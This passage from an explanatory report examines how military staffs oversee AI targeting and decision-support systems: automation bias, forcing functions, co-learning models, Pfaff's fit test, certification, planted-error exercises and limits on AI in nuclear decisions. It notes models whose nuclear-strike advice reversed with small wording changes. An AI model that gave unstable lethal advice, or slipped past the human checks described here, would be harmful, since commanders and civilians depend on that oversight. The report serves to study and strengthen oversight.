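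According to research cited in *AI Watchdog*, making people commit to an answer before they see the advice, or making them wait for the advice, reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in single decisions. But three similar measures failed in an experiment with 373 people on assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among those who least enjoy effortful thinking. The West Point experiment also had people answer before seeing the advice, but it had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how many errors this prevented.

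The procedure can also make people stubborn. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people discounted advice that was far from their first judgement. In the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42 percent lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer. This resistance is useful if confident people are usually right, but otherwise the procedure replaces automation bias with algorithm aversion.

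No staff could apply the procedure to every image, because a large part of the software's purpose is to select which images people look at. A staff could apply it to a random sample that includes images in which the software marked nothing. This would also catch some errors of omission, which most other changes to the screen do not affect.

A short prompt takes less time. In an experiment on AI-assisted writing, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that asking users to check the assumptions behind an AI's plan reduced both overreliance and underreliance without adding to their mental load. Adding a second kind of prompt brought no clear benefit. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. A targeting screen could display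 the question "What would this building look like if it were a school?" After many targets, though, people might answer it as automatically as they click "approve".

### Learning together over time

In co-learning, soldiers and a system adapt to each other. The soldiers learn where the system fails, the system learns from their corrections, and commanders adjust how much the system is allowed to do. This could narrow the gap in reasoning as well as improve how soldiers rely on the system.

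Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, turned the idea into a set of equations. The most important one for commanders describes how the AI's authority, $U$, changes over time:

$$\dot{U} = k_1T + k_2S - k_3\sigma$$

Authority grows with trust ($T$) and with how closely the person and the machine agree about the situation ($S$), and shrinks as uncertainty ($\sigma$) rises. The $k$ terms set the strength of each effect. Maathuis and Cools simulated an hour of planning for a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city, where the attack might also cut hospital data links. At first the person and the AI learned from each other and trust rose. Then trust collapsed faster than the system's controls could reduce the AI's authority. The expected military advantage outweighed the expected civilian harm for only 44 percent of the hour, so the attack failed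 the model's legal test.

No soldiers took part, so the simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions. One odd assumption is that military advantage depends partly on the AI's authority, so giving the AI less authority automatically makes the attack look less worthwhile. Maathuis and Cools also cite a 2025 experiment by van den Bosch and colleagues, in which people worked with a robot on a search and rescue task. Structured co-learning improved people's understanding of the robot but did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

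Co-learning can also spread mistakes. If a tired analyst keeps rejecting correct detections of launchers under camouflage nets, a system that learns from him may stop showing them. Its output will then match his judgments more often, which an observer could mistake for progress.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes treating opaque military AI much as handlers have long treated dogs, whose minds they can't inspect either. In this account, trust comes more from familiarity than from transparency, since owners often sense that something is wrong with a dog without knowing any animal psychology. Training also matters because it shapes how a dog carries out a command. A hunting Labrador and a guide dog will both fetch, but the hunting dog charges through obstacles while the guide dog takes care.

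Handlers would therefore start work while engineers are still training the system. They would study its data, watch its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would judge whether the system suits the conditions and halt a strike if it does not. Afterwards, they would help diagnose failures and have a say in any retraining.

Wood argues by analogy and reports no trial. The nearest evidence comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, whose soldiers noticed that an algorithm had trouble with changing weather. The comparison with dogs is weakest just before a mistake, when a dog may show fear or distraction but an algorithm's wrong label looks the same on the screen as a right one. Handlers, like other experts, also need plenty of feedback before their gut feelings deserve trust.

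Familiarity with a system can also become outdated. The language models in Maven changed within months in 2026, so a handler who had spent a year learning one model's faults would have had to start again. Wood adds that a fault in networked software can affect many weapons at once, whereas a dog's mistake affects one patrol.

Another risk is that soldiers become attached to their robots. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, and another who arrived at a repair shop in tears with a robot named Scooby-Doo. Pairing soldiers with a program that can move to a new machine might help, because they could keep the same partner if the robot were lost.

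### Pfaff's test of fit

A commander may know how accurate a model is but not whether to rely on the staff, software and data that produced an assessment. Pfaff proposes judging how well all three together fit the situation. He borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can reveal, and mysteries, which do not. Accuracy scores are much more useful for puzzles, such as identifying a vehicle, than for mysteries, such as what an enemy intends.

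His test has three parts. Representational fit means that the system shows the relevant facts accurately and intelligibly at an acceptable cost. Inferential fit means that people and software produce plausible explanations that can guide action. Output and adaptive fit means that those explanations lead to good, timely decisions and that the results improve the next round.

In an example from Pfaff, sensors find armoured vehicles in a contested valley. The vehicles are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack, so the software flags them as unusual. The staff suspects a feint, or a guard around something valuable such as an air-defence battery, and tells the software to search for radio signals and supply vehicles.

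For representational fit, the staff would check how old each sighting is, which parts of the valley no sensor has covered and how the screen shows doubt. It would also ask whether collecting more data would emit signals that reveal its own position. One of Pfaff's measures is the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{true alarms}}{2\times\text{true alarms}+\text{false alarms}+\text{misses}}$$

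With the same software, the "95 percent accurate" classifier from the earlier example has an F1 score of about 0.28 where most objects are harmless, but 0.95 at the assembly area.

For inferential fit, Pfaff suggests scoring how well each hypothesis explains, ignores or contradicts the evidence, and including the possibility that nothing unusual is happening. Suppose the search finds radar signals but no supply lorries. With invented scores, the staff's table might look like this:

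| Evidence | Guarding air defence | Feint | Nothing unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular spacing | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Radar signals nearby | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| No supply lorries | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | +1 | +2 | −2 |

The feint hypothesis leads by a point. An analyst then notices that the last drone pass was at noon and that this enemy moves supplies at night. The absence of lorries therefore no longer counts for or against any hypothesis, and the air-defence battery hypothesis takes the lead by two points to one. The hypotheses were reasonable, but their ranking depended on the age of the pictures. Neither lead is a good reason to strike, and a drone pass after dark would be an easy way to learn more.

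The staff would judge adaptive fit by checking whether the night pass changed its opinion, whether the result went back into the database, and whether anyone reconsidered the goal as well as the target. Pfaff wants staffs to repeat the scoring in every cycle and watch the trend.

The test's main attraction is that it covers every layer of the gap, but nobody has yet shown that staffs who use it make better decisions. It has thirteen measures, and staff at a busy headquarters might fill them in after they have already decided. Many scores are judgements by people who may already have seen the explanation the software ranked highest. An enemy could also place a radar transmitter in the trees to raise the score of a wrong hypothesis. Pfaff accepts that a decision can be fully assessed only after it is carried out. Even then, the outcome may not show whether the plan was sound.

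### Scope, data and qualified users

CSET's guidance is simpler and applies mostly to the organisation. It advises commanders to consider a system's scope, its data and how people interact with it. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in Houston may fail in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. The right scope also depends on the user. A tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer could mislead a senior commander who lacks the background to notice an omission. CSET is especially wary of chatbots that companies present as all-purpose helpers, because users have no clear sign of what these chatbots can't do reliably.

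Commanders should separate predictions based on physics, such as where a missile will land, from predictions about people. There are at most hundreds of examples of uprisings, and social media give a skewed picture of public opinion. Commanders should therefore give a forecast of unrest much less weight than a forecast of a missile's path, even if both look the same on screen.

CSET first recommends deciding when and where a unit may use a system, and ending that permission when conditions change. The US Navy already limits its Close-in Weapons System this way. The weapon can fire by itself, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions. CSET also wants operators involved in lethal decisions to pass examinations, and units to renew their certification often. A designated officer in each unit would report AI failures to a central collection that other units could search.

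These are sensible practices from other areas of military safety, but CSET reports no trial of them with AI. Certification could also fall behind the software. Someone certified to use Maven in the spring of 2026 might have qualified on a system that no longer existed by autumn.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that opacity and brittleness are design problems and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. It therefore recommends certifying systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. A test at that stage could rule out a poor design but could not reveal records that go out of date years later, so armed forces also need checks after systems are fielded.

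### Vetting, rehearsed failure and the right to refuse

American doctrine leaves target vetting to the commander's discretion. A mandatory rule could keep a target off the strike list until someone other than its proposer had checked it, and could make each check expire after a set time. Repeated reviews did not prevent the strike on the school at Minab, however, so the rule would also have to require evidence that is independent of the target's entry and newer than it, such as a recent image or a business listing. The changes to Maven after the strike partly meet this requirement. Without enough reviewers, mandatory checks would soon become a formality.

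Exercises in which the system makes deliberate errors address reliance on it and let the organisation estimate how many errors its reviewers miss, a measurement it otherwise lacks. Airport security software already inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners afterwards whether they noticed. A targeting staff could similarly plant false labels in an exercise. If reviewers caught 45 of 60 planted errors, their catch rate would be 75 percent. If they also found 30 genuine errors in the same material, there were probably about 40 in all, of which they missed 10. The estimate of missed errors would be too low if the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones. The organisers would also need a foolproof way to keep planted targets out of real strike lists.

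Exercises with the system switched off test how well people work without it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that pressure to cut people and time from decisions could leave armed forces less able to cope when the software fails. Twenty people who do the work of 2,000 with Maven will not be able to do that much without it. An exercise would show how many targets they can still handle properly, and a commander could plan for that number. It would also give analysts practice at finding launchers in unmarked images, though nobody knows how often they would need such practice to keep the skill.

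Authority to refuse protects the person who notices a mistake. A workable rule would let any analyst put a target on hold, but let only a named officer lift the hold, with a written reason. In the earlier example, five people might notice a wrong recommendation. If three in four of those who noticed spoke up, instead of one in four, the commander's chance of hearing an objection would rise from 32 to 72 percent.

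Refusals also cause delay. If each of the five objected by mistake to 2 percent of sound targets, together they would hold up nearly one in ten. On a day with 1,000 targets, that would mean about 96 needless holds. If each hold took two hours to resolve, the work would keep eight extra reviewers busy around the clock. A staff without those reviewers will be tempted to lift holds automatically, and analysts will soon stop placing them.

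Legal responsibility also shapes commanders' incentives. Pfaff points out that if the law holds commanders responsible for whatever they should have known, they may avoid systems they can't fully understand. If it holds them responsible only for what they could have known, an opaque machine gives them a good excuse. A written record of holds would help by showing what a commander had heard.

### Close the gap, manage it or abstain

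Some specialists think better models and training can close most of the gap. Their best evidence is that many failures attributed to AI have ordinary, repairable causes. Software that compares targets with public maps might have found the school at Minab. A language model's explanations helped people beat the AI on the law test. The West Point cadets handled advice better than civilians, though training may not have been the reason.

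Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make a strong case for wider use of AI in supply and air planning. The American cycle for planning air missions takes 72 hours, and they think AI could shorten it greatly. The main obstacle they identify is missing data. In one of their examples, a target needs four missiles of one type, and a squadron has two aircraft and two pilots to carry them. The software can't determine whether those pilots are qualified to use the missile unless the squadron shares its records. Supplying those records is quite easy, and a planner can check the answer by telephone. The savings they expect are projections based on Maven's success with artillery, not measured results.

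The case for closing the gap is much weaker when nobody can look up the answer. More accurate models have not reliably improved the performance of human-machine teams, and no amount of training will enable an officer to know what an enemy commander has not yet decided.

People who want to manage the gap think some of the difference is worth keeping. Software that reasoned exactly as an analyst does would make the same mistakes, so its agreement would give her no further reason to think she was right. The team experiments partly support this view, because in the best combinations each side found what the other missed. Bode also argues that human-machine interaction is not a straightforward problem to solve, because sharing decisions with machines raises legal and ethical questions as well as practical ones.

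However, differences between human and machine reasoning are useful only to people who can tell which is right, and participants often could not. Managing the gap also takes time and staff, which headquarters have tended to devote to more targets instead. The gap can also become an excuse for leaving defects in place. An unlinked database, for example, needs to be fixed, not managed as a difference in reasoning.

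The case for abstaining is strongest for decisions that are rare, irreversible and impossible to rehearse realistically, above all the use of nuclear weapons. The Global Challenges Foundation argues that AI systems can behave unpredictably in situations their training data does not cover, and that military AI raises the risk of escalation. In the war games, small changes in wording or language could reverse a model's advice on a nuclear strike, and a leader in a real crisis could not wait to find out which version was right. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends preserving human judgement by limiting AI's role in decisions, and having senior decision-makers help test the systems they will rely on.

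Militaries would still make errors without language models, as the crew of the Vincennes did when it misjudged an airliner. Giving up software that spots false alarms could also lead to deaths. CSET does not consider the flaws of decision-support systems enough reason to avoid them altogether. This seems right for most military work, because people can test the software on similar cases and stop using it if it does badly. Nobody can do that with nuclear war, so the burden of proof there should fall on those who want to use the software's advice.

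Abstention would also be hard to enforce. A government could forbid its staff to ask a model whether to launch, but the president's briefing might still rest on intelligence that a model had summarised earlier. A ban on AI advice would need the same record of sources that a good target list needs, because without one staff could break the ban unknowingly.
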